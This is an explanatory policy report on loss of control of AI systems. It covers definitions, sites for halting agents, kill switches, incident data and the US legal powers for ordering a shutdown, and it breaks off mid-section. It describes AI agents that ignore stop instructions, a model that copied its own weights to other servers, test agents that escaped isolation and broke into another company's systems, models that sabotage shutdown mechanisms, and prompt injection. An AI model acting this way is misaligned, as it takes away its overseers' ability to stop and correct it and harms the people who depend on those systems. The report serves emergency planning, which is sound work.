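# Legal powers and emergency planning for losing control of an AI system

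## What counts as losing control of an AI system

Loss of control of an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that the system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot promptly correct or stop it. Switching it off, the usual remedy for a faulty computer program, may fail or cause harm because the system can run on machines that belong to someone else, in another country, or inside a service people depend on. In such cases, stopping it is a legal and organisational problem as well as a technical one, because someone must have the power to order a stop, someone must be able to carry out the order, and those who relied on the system must manage without it.

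### Models, agents and the firms behind them

The core of a modern AI system is a model, a program that has learned from large amounts of data how to produce text, computer code or other outputs. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each part of its network affects the next. Training a model to find good weights is expensive. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, needs far less equipment. The weights are computer files, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training.

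A model only turns inputs into outputs. Developers make it into a usable system by adding other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat window, filters and web access. An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools such as code, accounts and web services. Someone gives it a goal, and the surrounding software lets the model plan a step, take it, read the result and go on to the next, with little or no human checking in between. An agent may therefore delete a file or send a payment by mistake before anyone looks, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually does harm only when a person acts on it.

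The developer is the firm that trains the model, the deployer is the organisation that uses it, and the cloud operator is the firm whose computers it runs on. One company can fill all three roles. More often, a deployer sends requests over the internet to a model on the developer's or a cloud operator's machines, and either of them can cut off the deployer's access. Some developers instead publish the model's weights for anyone to download. A deployer can then run the model on its own computers, where the developer cannot shut it off.

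### How much has to go wrong

Researchers and legislators generally agree that losing control of an AI system means its operators can no longer restrain it, but they disagree about how bad things must be before the term applies. This matters because a legal power needs a trigger, which sets out what facts must hold and how strong the evidence for them must be before officials can use the power.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research institute RAND by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), describes loss of control as situations where human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Because the consequences need only be "potentially" catastrophic, an event that has so far done no serious harm can qualify, which suits emergency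 planners who want to act early. The definition is less suitable for a statute because it does not settle who judges whether oversight was adequate, or by what standard. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and they urged governments to agree on a shared definition with developers.

Other definitions are wider or much narrower. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, as *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes it, refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would, as worded, cover any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for systems outside anyone's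 control where regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Their glossary and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) instead use the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The two phrases are not equivalent, because a clear path could still be extremely costly, for instance if it required shutting down every data centre in a region.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a playbook from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, applied the definitions to two real incidents. A coding agent wiped a company's production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase for a user who had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Read literally, the European Code's definition covers both incidents, since nobody could reliably direct either agent, while a definition that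 requires no clear path to regaining control covers neither, because regaining control was simple. Stix and colleagues think the literal reading is a mistake because the Code classes loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and the loss of a single database hardly has such an impact.

Their own solution was to grade events. They went through 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios in them, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage. They then placed each scenario on two scales: severity, which is how many people it affects and how badly, and persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. Three degrees came out of this:

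- Deviation covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience, are easy to contain, and stay below about $1.4 billion in damage. Both the deleted database and the unwanted purchase belong here.
- Bounded loss of control covers events that cause great damage and are difficult, though possible, to contain. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall into this range.
- Strict loss of control covers harm that is maximal and permanent. The remaining four scenarios, all of them about human extinction, fall here.

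Stix and colleagues do not count a Deviation as loss of control, although it may be an early warning of it. They separate the two at $1.4 billion in damage, but legislators would be unwise to use that figure as a legal trigger. It comes from a 2011 assessment led by the US Department of Homeland Security, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and has been adjusted for inflation. The same assessment set the threshold at $100 million for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and for earthquakes and floods. An AI agent that did $500 million of damage to an electricity grid would therefore count as a Deviation, even though the assessment would class the same damage by a human hacker as a national-level event.

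The boundary did not come from the scenarios either, since the least costly of the 12 comes to about $30 billion. The literature seldom says how long an event would last, so Stix and colleagues used one dollar estimate for both severity and persistence. As a result, their graph cannot show an event that is severe but brief, or one that is slight but impossible to end. They say that none of the boundaries is exact and that the scheme is meant to guide intuition.

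*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) defines loss of control by how hard it is to regain control. It adopts Bengio and colleagues' definition, which covers cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and treats the two separately. Responders need a plan for the extremely costly cases, where they can still act, but no response plan will help when regaining control is impossible, so the only useful work is making such cases less likely beforehand. This distinction is sensible for organizing preparation but less helpful during an event, because officials in the first hours will not know which kind of case they face and will have to proceed as if recovery were possible.

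Cases where regaining control is impossible are also not the same as Strict loss of control. Gruetzemacher expects them to vary in severity and allows that some would lead to a bad, irreversible state of affairs without extinction or catastrophe. At the lower end, the paper uses "sub-LOC" for cases where oversight has weakened but can still be restored in a straightforward way. The scheme is not wholly consistent, because its mildest class of incident includes events that a developer can trivially stop without outside help, while its definition of loss of control starts with cases where regaining control is extremely costly.

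A shutdown power needs a lower threshold than either of these schemes provides. If officials may act only after losses of $1.4 billion, or only once recovery has become extremely costly, they can use the power only when it is least useful. Laws and emergency plans would work better if they were based on loss-of-control events, in which an AI system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot promptly correct or stop it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026) gives a similar description, of an operator who can no longer prevent, constrain or revert what the system does. The deleted database would not count as a loss-of-control event if the owner could halt the agent when the damage came to light. An agent that keeps working after its operators have told it to stop would count, even if it has not yet broken anything. What counts as prompt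 depends on the task. An hour may be tolerable for an agent that drafts invoices but far too long for one that helps to balance a power grid.

The test excludes the passive ceding of control, which several researchers count as loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* includes it, and Gruetzemacher includes the case of a society that has relied on AI systems for so long that it can no longer do without them. This may well be a serious danger, but each system in such a society could be working within its limits, and it would not be obvious which one an order should stop.

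Control is also relative to a particular party. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) criticizes the literature for rarely defining control before discussing its loss. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and points out that one party can lose control while another keeps it. For example, a developer whose instructions no longer affect an agent may have lost control of it, while the customer on whose premises it runs can still unplug it. Whoever drafts a shutdown order needs to know which of them to address.

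### Misuse, software faults and cyberattacks

In the first hours of an event, operators mostly see symptoms, such as an account that logs in at odd times or a process that restarts after someone has ended it. A thief with a stolen password, a defective update, or an AI agent acting without anyone's instructions could all cause these symptoms.

In deliberate misuse, a person intends the harm and uses the AI system as a tool. Bengio and colleagues therefore separate malicious use from loss of control, which they class as a malfunction. The two categories can overlap, however. Bengio and colleagues accept that somebody might design or instruct a system to undermine human control, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that loss of control could follow from a deliberate human decision to release a highly autonomous system. Such an event begins with a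 person's choice, possibly a criminal one, but the system would keep running even if police arrested that person.

An ordinary software fault and a loss-of-control event both produce behaviour that nobody intended. In a loss-of-control event, however, the operators' normal means of correction, such as a restart or a return to an earlier version, have failed or come too late. This can happen even when no system is resisting its operators. Gruetzemacher distinguishes adversarial loss of control, where a system works against human attempts to restrain it, from accidental loss of control, where for example many agents interact faster than people can supervise them.

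Outsiders would find it hard to tell a human-run cyberattack from a loss of control, because an AI agent outside its operators' control might use the same techniques against the same targets. Some cases are mixed. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a website or database that an agent will read, and the agent then acts against its user's intentions. A person is responsible for the attack but may have no way to stop the agent.

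The definition matters because governments have no general power to stop dangerous machines, and many emergency powers presuppose an enemy, a crime or a natural disaster. If an agent escaped its operators' limits on a domestic company's servers, with nobody directing it, there would be no hostile state or natural disaster, and there may be no offender with the intent that a criminal charge requires. Officials could try to stretch an existing power, perhaps by treating the event as an intrusion by persons unknown. But the company could dispute that label, and the system might keep running until the dispute was resolved.

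Lawmakers can avoid part of this by naming the event in advance. China did so in its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents beside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Such a listing gives planners a reason to prepare, but it does not by itself give anyone the right to switch off a company's computers. Lawmakers also need to choose the name carefully, because "loss of control" already has other meanings in regulation. Stix and colleagues found it used for an aircraft that leaves its intended flight path and for radioactive material that has gone missing.

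### Authority and capacity

A shutdown order is a legally binding government instruction to limit, suspend or end the operation of a system. Whether it works depends on both authority, the legal right to order or carry out a stop, and capacity, the practical means of doing so. Capacity includes knowing where the system runs, having access to the machines and having staff who can act in time.

The people with the authority to shut down an AI system are often not the people with the capacity to do it. A minister might have the legal power to order a system offline without knowing which building it is in. A night-shift technician at the data centre might be able to disconnect it in minutes but have no right to, because the customer has paid for uninterrupted service. Disconnecting it anyway may expose the technician's employer to a claim for damages, but the system keeps running while the technician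 waits for permission.

The balance can also change during an event. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Gruetzemacher makes the related point that closing data centres and networks helps only if the system depends on infrastructure the authorities can reach. A government's capacity to intervene may therefore shrink over time, even as accumulating evidence tends to strengthen its legal case for doing so.

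The United States had settled neither its legal powers nor its emergency plans for losing control of an AI system when the think tank CNAS (2025) reviewed federal preparedness in November 2025. CNAS described the government's AI Action Plan as a high-level blueprint that left open questions about implementation and authorities, and it called for stronger federal means of detecting and containing serious AI incidents.

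### An example case

The following case is hypothetical. An American developer has trained a model and sells an agent that runs on it. One morning the developer's engineers see the agent carrying out work that nobody assigned. They instruct it to stop, and it carries on. They do not know the reason, which could be a defect, a hidden instruction from an intruder, or a goal that the model picked up in training and that its developers never intended. Nobody has been hurt and the damage so far is small. The agent is running in four places:

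- **(a) The developer's own servers.** The developer owns the machines, holds the weights and employs the people who could turn the system off. A government would need a power over the developer only if the developer hesitated or refused.
- **(b) Another firm's cloud.** The developer rents computers from a cloud operator, which can disconnect them but cannot easily see what the agent is doing on them. Other customers' work runs in the same buildings.
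- **(c) An electricity company.** The company uses the model to schedule power, that is, to plan which plants will generate how much and when. A sudden stop could disturb the supply unless the company has a fallback, a manual or technical substitute that does not depend on the agent.
- **(d) A server abroad.** A copy of the weights is running on a machine in another country, whose owner has no contract with the developer. Nobody has established whether an employee, a thief or the agent itself put the copy there.

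Some research supports the last possibility. Bengio and colleagues report a laboratory study in which a model, given the opportunity, copied to new servers what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights.

Stix and colleagues would class this case as a Deviation because the damage is so small. It is still a loss-of-control event, because the instruction to stop has failed and the engineers have no quick alternative that reaches all four places. They could probably shut down (a) before lunch, but the copy at (d) would still be running, and the electricity company would still need a schedule for the evening.

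## Where a running AI system can be stopped

An AI agent has no single off switch because it runs in more than one place. The model that chooses the next step usually runs on one firm's servers, the program that carries out the step may run on another's, and the accounts and databases it acts on may belong to still other firms. A company can turn off any of its own servers, but *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (Axios, 2026) points out that powerful systems run across many computers, so turning off one does not stop the whole system.

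The most important division is between the model and the program that acts on its output. When someone asks a model to send an email, the model only produces a request. A separate program, which holds the password to the email account, sends it. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law has dealt with halting dangerous machines, Perez (2026) concludes that output in which a model resists shutdown has no effect until a program acts on it. That program is conventional software, so people can stop it by conventional means, such as cutting its connection or revoking its credentials (the passwords and digital keys that let it use an account or service). This helps only if they can reach the program and know what it has already started.

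### Six places to intervene

Perez identifies six sites of interruption, or places where someone can halt a running system. The table does not list them in the order in which to act.

| Site | Who usually controls it | What a halt achieves | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Developer | The model produces no new output | The program may carry out instructions it already has |
| Interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The agent loses a tool, such as an email account | The program may retry, or find another tool or route |
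| The server running the agent's program | Deployer or cloud operator | The program stops on that server | The model still answers other users, and the program can start again elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Developer | The model stops answering requests | The program keeps running, with tool requests already under way |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | The system loses computing power | Chips already sold keep working, because export controls cover their purchase and not their use |
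| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The machines on that supply stop | Anything the agent has done or started elsewhere |

The list is not exhaustive. In July 2026 about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing, and had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate through a shared store of software components. OpenAI had intended them to read the store but not change it. About 700 of the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez counts the shared store as another place where someone could have interrupted them.

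The developer normally controls both the model and the servers it runs on, and a halt at either has much the same effect on a given agent. The practical difference is probably how many customers a halt affects. A developer can refuse output to a single account, whereas shutting down the servers cuts off every customer who depends on them. Both entries in the table assume that the developer runs the model. If a deployer has downloaded the weights, the deployer controls both the model and the servers.

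Cutting off an agent's tools allows a more selective stop. Agent Kill Switch, a product from the software firm Salesforce, lets an operator halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company's account by blocking the credentials the agent needs. Axios reports Salesforce's claim that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. However, an operator can block only the credentials it knows about. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes withdrawing an agent's access as harder than removing a departing employee's. An employee leaves once, but an operator may need to withdraw an agent's access whenever a task ends, a tool or model changes, a credential leaks or someone tampers with the agent's memory. An agent cleared to read a calendar may later gain access to email or payments without any change to its own code, making the operator's list of what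 to revoke out of date.

Shutting down the server that runs an AI program does not prevent someone from restarting the program. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes software from the chip maker Nvidia that runs an agent inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Once an operator deletes the sandbox, the frozen agent cannot resume, and restarting a sandbox issues new credentials that make the old ones useless. Nvidia also states that a hardware monitor, separate from the machine the agent runs on, can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its boundary. Such a monitor can act only on agents that someone has set it up to monitor.

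Controls built into the processors are further off. In 2024 CNAS proposed chips that would work only with a valid operating licence. They would stop if nobody renewed the licence, without anyone having to order it. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need to be made harder to bypass. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, however, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated hardware controls on AI computing as low in readiness, their grade for technologies without a working prototype. They saw no technical hurdle to controls on whole data centres, so for now an emergency stop would depend on data centre operators.

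Cutting the power stops only the machines on that supply. It can also corrupt the logs investigators would need to find out what the agent had done, and it would stop any other work in the same building. Barnett and colleagues consider shutdown relatively straightforward while a system is confined to data centres, but they are unsure whether it is feasible once the system has spread widely across personal computers.

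### What a halt leaves behind

None of the six halts reverses what an agent has already done outside its own computers, such as sending messages, making payments or altering records, including records in databases the deployer owns. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent sells an investor's holdings faster than the investor can read the confirmations. Stopping the agent prevents further sales, but reversing the completed ones is slow, costly and incomplete. In another, an agent that allocates energy takes down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not restart the plants, which take days to recover their capacity.

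Work that an agent has started may continue after the agent is stopped. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), which deals with agents under test, gives the examples of an agent that has passed work to another agent, scheduled an action for later, or launched a program that runs independently. Saved instructions and changed settings can also affect other software after the agent has stopped, and stopping it may trigger new activity. The paper proposes a shutdown controller with records that the agents cannot alter. When someone stops an agent, the controller uses the records to find related work, cancels running and pending tasks, disables schedules and revokes access. It then looks for anything that could continue or restart. This approach depends on complete, accurate records and on outside services that support cancellation.

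Agents that create other agents make the records harder to keep. Under the scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI*, revoking an agent's authority invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of its sub-agents. The paper also mentions an observation, cited by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, that stopping an agent may require action on each of its sub-agents. Both can be true, because revocation only removes access that derives from the revoked credential. A sub-agent that has obtained an account some other way would keep it.

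### Four kinds of stop

Emergency stops existed long before computers, and Perez compares AI agents with an escalator, a chemical plant and a railway. These examples help explain the idea of a safe state, in which a system has stopped and the stop causes no further harm.

An escalator's safe state is standing still. The danger is visible, anyone may press the stop button, and pressing it is usually safe. Yet in February 2026, when a man became caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked button. He died ten days later. A needless stop can also throw riders off balance, so Washington's transit authority has used a gradual stop when there is no emergency.

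A chemical plant holds heat, pressure and half-finished reactions, so cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the release that operators want to prevent. Operators therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, bringing it to a condition that engineers have defined beforehand. Automatic equipment does the same when a reading crosses a threshold, and in a common design a loss of power or signal also moves the process towards that condition. Attackers can target this equipment. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram its safety controllers.

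A stopped train is an obstacle for the one behind it, so what counts as a safe state depends on the surrounding network. When a passenger pulls the alarm between stations on a current British carriage, it alerts the driver instead of applying the brakes. The driver may carry on to the next platform, where people can get out safely.

Responders who cut power to a machine could release an AI agent if that machine was also running the software containing it. A similar failure occurred in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in July 2013. A train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above the town, held partly by hand brakes and partly by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. After a fire broke out in the locomotive, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With the engine off, the air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and killed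 47 people.

An agent can pose all these difficulties at once. It would be in a safe state only if it had no pending tasks, no working credentials and no schedule or sub-agent that could restart it, and if any essential service that relied on it had a fallback. The European Union's AI Act requires certain systems to be able to halt "in a safe state", but none of the forty instruments Perez surveyed, including the Act, defines the term.

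A sufficiently capable agent may also act against the mechanism meant to stop it. In experiments that Perez reviews, some leading models interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task in up to 97 percent of runs, even though the researchers had explicitly told them to allow the shutdown. These situations were artificial, and models often suspect that someone is testing them. In a set of more realistic and harmless scenarios, the rate was about 16 percent, among the lowest for any kind of misbehaviour in that test, but nobody knows the rate in ordinary use.

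Agents can also be too obedient. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A reliable way to stop an agent therefore cannot depend on the agent's cooperation, and it must include a check on who is giving the order.

Older practice also offers a rule for cases of doubt, which is to assume danger. Under the 1898 rule book of London's Metropolitan Railway, staff placed small explosive charges on the track to warn drivers. If no further signal followed the explosion, the driver had to treat the silence as a danger signal. OpenAI adopted a similar default after the Hugging Face incident. According to Axios, an automated monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm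 is false. OpenAI says it wants shutdown to become fully automatic for severe issues. Both the current process and automatic shutdown depend on the monitor raising the alarm.

### How often anyone stopped a harmful system

To find out what happens in practice, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms that a nonprofit maintains. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each coded 1,400 incidents without seeing the other's answers. Perez then settled their disagreements using rules and his own judgment. After he set aside 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, or about 80 percent. The other 241 incidents divide as follows:

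- In 76, a private organisation, such as the developer, withdrew or suspended the system.
- In 58, a government agency or other executive authority ordered the stop.
- In 41, a court ordered it.
- In 34, a platform or cloud provider cut the system off.
- In 32, a technical mechanism inside the system stopped it in real time.

A built-in kill switch was the least common way to stop a harmful system. In a more typical case, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of it producing racist messages.

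The study also assessed whether a stop was possible in the 972 incidents without one. In 340 of them, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible but lacked either legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or the necessary technology (126 cases). COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, is an example of missing authority. Its inaccuracy and racial skew were well documented, but no institution had the job of suspending it.

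The reverse is true of agentic systems, which in this study include self-driving vehicles and patrolling robots as well as software agents. Of the 35 agentic cases with something missing, 30 lacked the technical means to stop the system and only 5 lacked the authority. In those 30 cases, giving officials the right to order a stop would have achieved little unless someone had also built the means to carry it out.

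The overall count of 506 is less reliable than it looks. The two models agreed on what had stopped a system in 80 percent of incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only 60 percent. After adjusting for chance, their agreement scores were 0.46 and 0.32 respectively, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Perez points out that this measure understates agreement when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. He also re-examined 24 mostly difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding in five. There is no agreement figure for the choice between a legal and a technical gap.

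That choice also depended on a convention in the coding rules, which treated deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps on the ground that the main thing missing was a duty to take the material down. To test the effect, Perez reversed the 78 cases that a related tie-breaking rule had settled, which lowered the legal share from 80 percent to between 68 and 77 percent. But both models' explanations cited the convention in 249 of the 506 legal cases. The legal share would fall to about 41 percent if all 249 counted as technical gaps, and to about 67 percent if they were left out. The claim that authority is usually what is missing therefore holds for other kinds of harm, but the 80 percent figure depends heavily on how the study classifies deepfakes.

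The convention has little effect on the agentic result, but that result rests on few cases. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved agentic systems, and the 30 technical gaps among them were in 15 vehicles, 8 robots, 6 software agents and one other system. Six cases support only tentative conclusions about software agents. The study classed only two incidents as resistance to a stop: a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot that kept returning to a political topic after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither clearly involved a system planning to avoid being shut down. The database contains only reported events, so it probably misses many cases in which someone quietly stopped a system before it did harm.

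### The six sites in the example case

In the example case, the developer probably controls the first four sites on its own servers (a) and can also cut their power, so it can stop the agent there. But if the electricity company's program (c) sends its requests to the model on those same servers, shutting them down too quickly would also end the power scheduling before anyone had started the fallback. The engineers therefore need to follow a set order of steps, as at a chemical plant. They could immediately revoke the agent's access to other tools and cancel its pending tasks, then shut down the servers once the electricity company is ready to schedule by hand.

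On the rented machines (b), the developer can revoke credentials and try to end the program. If that fails, the cloud operator can shut down the machines even without understanding what the agent is doing. Cutting power to the building would stop other customers' work too.

The electricity company can disconnect the agent from its scheduling system without stopping the model anywhere. Its staff would then have to check the instructions the agent had already sent to power plants, because those may still take effect.

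If a copy is running on a server abroad (d), the developer controls none of the six sites. The machine's owner could switch it off, and the local utility could cut its power, but someone would first have to find the machine and persuade one of them to act. In the meantime, the developer can cancel any of its own credentials that the copy is using. The copy would lose the tools that require those credentials but keep running.

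## Existing American powers over AI developers and data centres

Perez reports that Congress has not given officials a general power to order that a dangerous AI system be stopped, and that state AI laws impose duties to report, assess or disclose but do not let anyone interrupt a system. If the developer in the example case refused to act, the federal government would have to rely on laws that Congress wrote for other purposes, such as controlling exports or keeping the armed forces supplied.

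The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, has catalogued many of these laws. In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) asked whether the government could use them to track and license advanced models and the hardware behind them. They concluded that it could not do all of this, but they found powers that could cover parts of it and ranked them by likely usefulness.

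That ranking is a poor guide to which powers could stop a system that is already running. The Defense Production Act ranked first, but the part the government had already applied to AI only lets officials demand information. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act of 1934, one of the government's powers over communications, ranked lower and was judged unlikely to be used, yet it is the only power that the summary table describes as allowing a shutdown of devices. The more general powers differ in whether they would let an official stop the agent on the developer's own servers (a) or on another firm's cloud (b).

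### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the President to restrict exports for reasons of national security or foreign policy, without declaring an emergency. The Commerce Department runs the system, mainly by requiring companies to get a licence before sending controlled items to particular countries or customers. Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules risks up to 20 years in prison.

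The department can act within a day, because its regulations let it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. In August 2022 it told Nvidia that exports of its most advanced AI chips to China and Russia needed a licence, with immediate effect. The statute also exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally makes agencies consult the public before issuing a rule and lets companies challenge the result in court. A company can still challenge an order on fewer grounds, such as that it violates the Constitution or exceeds the statute.

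The Act's export controls apply only when something is exported, which means sending an item out of the United States or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. An agent that runs on an American developer's servers, with only Americans working on it, involves neither. Officials could forbid the developer to send the weights abroad or to show the underlying technology to foreign staff, but on an ordinary reading of the Act they could not forbid it to run the model. The same applies if the model runs on an American cloud operator's machines. Even when a foreign customer uses the model, it is debatable whether the developer has exported anything, because the customer receives answers but no weights or source code.

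An export restriction can still take a model out of service indirectly. When the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company withdrew them from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality. In the example case, though, cutting off every customer would not stop the agent, because it runs on the developer's own machines and no longer depends on anyone's requests.

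Bullock and colleagues expected the government to make further use of export controls on AI. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that extended controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but in May it announced that it would rescind the rule.

### Sanctions and declared emergencies

Most American economic sanctions are based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The Act lets the President block property or prohibit people from using or transferring it, and an order can take effect as soon as the President signs it. The Treasury Department usually enforces these orders.

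The President must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source lies wholly or substantially outside the United States. In the example case, nobody yet knows why the agent ignored its instruction. The threat has a foreign source if an intruder abroad planted a hidden instruction, but it began in an American data centre if the model picked up an unintended goal in training. The copy on a foreign server (d) would let government lawyers argue that the threat is partly foreign, and judges seldom second-guess a President's finding that an emergency exists.

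A second obstacle, which is harder to argue away, is that the power over property applies only where a foreign country or foreign national has an interest in the property. In the example case, American companies own the machines at both (a) and (b). Officials read "interest" broadly, so they could probably block machines that a sanctioned foreign customer had rented from the cloud operator. But it would be a stretch to treat a whole American data centre as foreign property because some of its customers live abroad.

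The President also may not use IEEPA to regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", in any format, unless certain other laws already control them. In 2020 federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia relied partly on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on the video app TikTok. A developer could argue that model weights and a model's answers are informational materials. The government would reply that weights work more like a machine than a film or a book. The outcome is uncertain, and the Supreme Court recently read the President's powers under IEEPA narrowly. In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026) it held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs.

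The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how a President declares the emergency that IEEPA requires. It does not define an emergency, so the President could declare one over an AI agent as soon as the engineers raised the alarm. Almost all the powers that a declaration makes available come from more than a hundred other statutory provisions, and the President must specify which of these he intends to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless he renews it, and Congress can end it sooner by a joint resolution, which he can veto.

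Declaring an emergency would therefore not stop the agent at (a) or (b). The President would still need to find a suitable power in those other provisions, none of which mentions AI systems that have escaped their operators' control.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to make sure that industry could supply the armed forces. It has since widened the Act's definition of national defence, which now includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. An AI agent that threatened the electricity supply could therefore fall within the Act's purposes, but the Act may not contain a power that would stop the agent.

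Three parts of the Defense Production Act remain in force. Title I lets the President require companies to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III lets him pay for new production through loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII grants several other powers, including the power to collect information.

Title III is currently the most used part of the Defense Production Act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that the Trump administration put $42 million towards a gas pipeline in October 2026, and earlier set aside up to $425 million for coal-fired power plants. The government could use such funding to pay for backup equipment long before a loss of control, but not to compel a developer to stop anything.

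Title I is compulsory and comes closer. The government could place a priority order for computing capacity with the cloud operator at (b), which would have to fill it before other customers' orders. If capacity were short, the operator might have to take machines away from the agent. This indirect method would fail if the operator had spare machines. Title I also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities. A bolder government lawyer might argue that the President could therefore allocate no computing power to a dangerous model, but that reading is untested.

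*The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, sets out further conditions for Title I. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without significantly disrupting that market. An order withholding computing power from a model would be roughly this kind of control. Computing power may well be scarce, but the government would be withholding it to stop the agent, not to obtain more of anything.

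Critics raised a similar objection when President Biden applied the Act to AI in 2023, arguing that it was about production and could not support restrictions. His Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require developers of powerful models to report on their training, security measures and safety test results. The order apparently relied on section 705, the information power in Title VII. Bullock and colleagues thought the critics' argument legally dubious as applied to reporting. It would be considerably stronger against a shutdown order, because that would be purely a restriction.

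Section 705 would nevertheless be useful during an event. It lets the government obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" and inspect a company's premises and property. Officials could use it to find out which machines the agent was running on, which credentials it held and who else was running the model. It applies to both the developer at (a) and the cloud operator at (b). However, the Commerce Department has mostly used it to survey whole industries, and a company could delay its answer well beyond the first hours by contesting a subpoena. The government also no longer has the standing reports it began to demand in January 2024, because President Trump rescinded Biden's order a year later, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

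Two other provisions of Title VII could make cooperation easier. One protects companies from liability for damages when they comply with an order under the Act. This would help a cloud operator that feared a customer's lawsuit, if the order had a basis in the Act. The other lets companies make voluntary agreements that would otherwise risk breaking antitrust law. CBS News reported in *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* that President Trump had invoked this provision so that munitions makers could work together on supply problems. Developers and cloud operators could use it to agree on how they would trace and disconnect an agent running across several firms. They would have to do this before an emergency, since such agreements take time to negotiate.

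Most of the Act is also temporary. When Bullock and colleagues wrote, it was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress later moved the date to 30 September 2026. The expiry clause, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces in *Termination of chapter*, covers Title I, Title III and section 705, but not the provisions on liability and voluntary agreements. In early September 2026 the President signed a stopgap law that extended defence production authorities among many others, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The law's general deadline is 11 December 2026, and Congress still had to decide what would happen after that date, according to Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026).

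H.R. 7688, which a House committee approved by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, would renew the Act for five years but narrow it. The President could use the priority power in Title I only after a declaration of a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A loss-of-control event would not qualify until the President declared a national emergency over it.

### Federal networks and federal purchases

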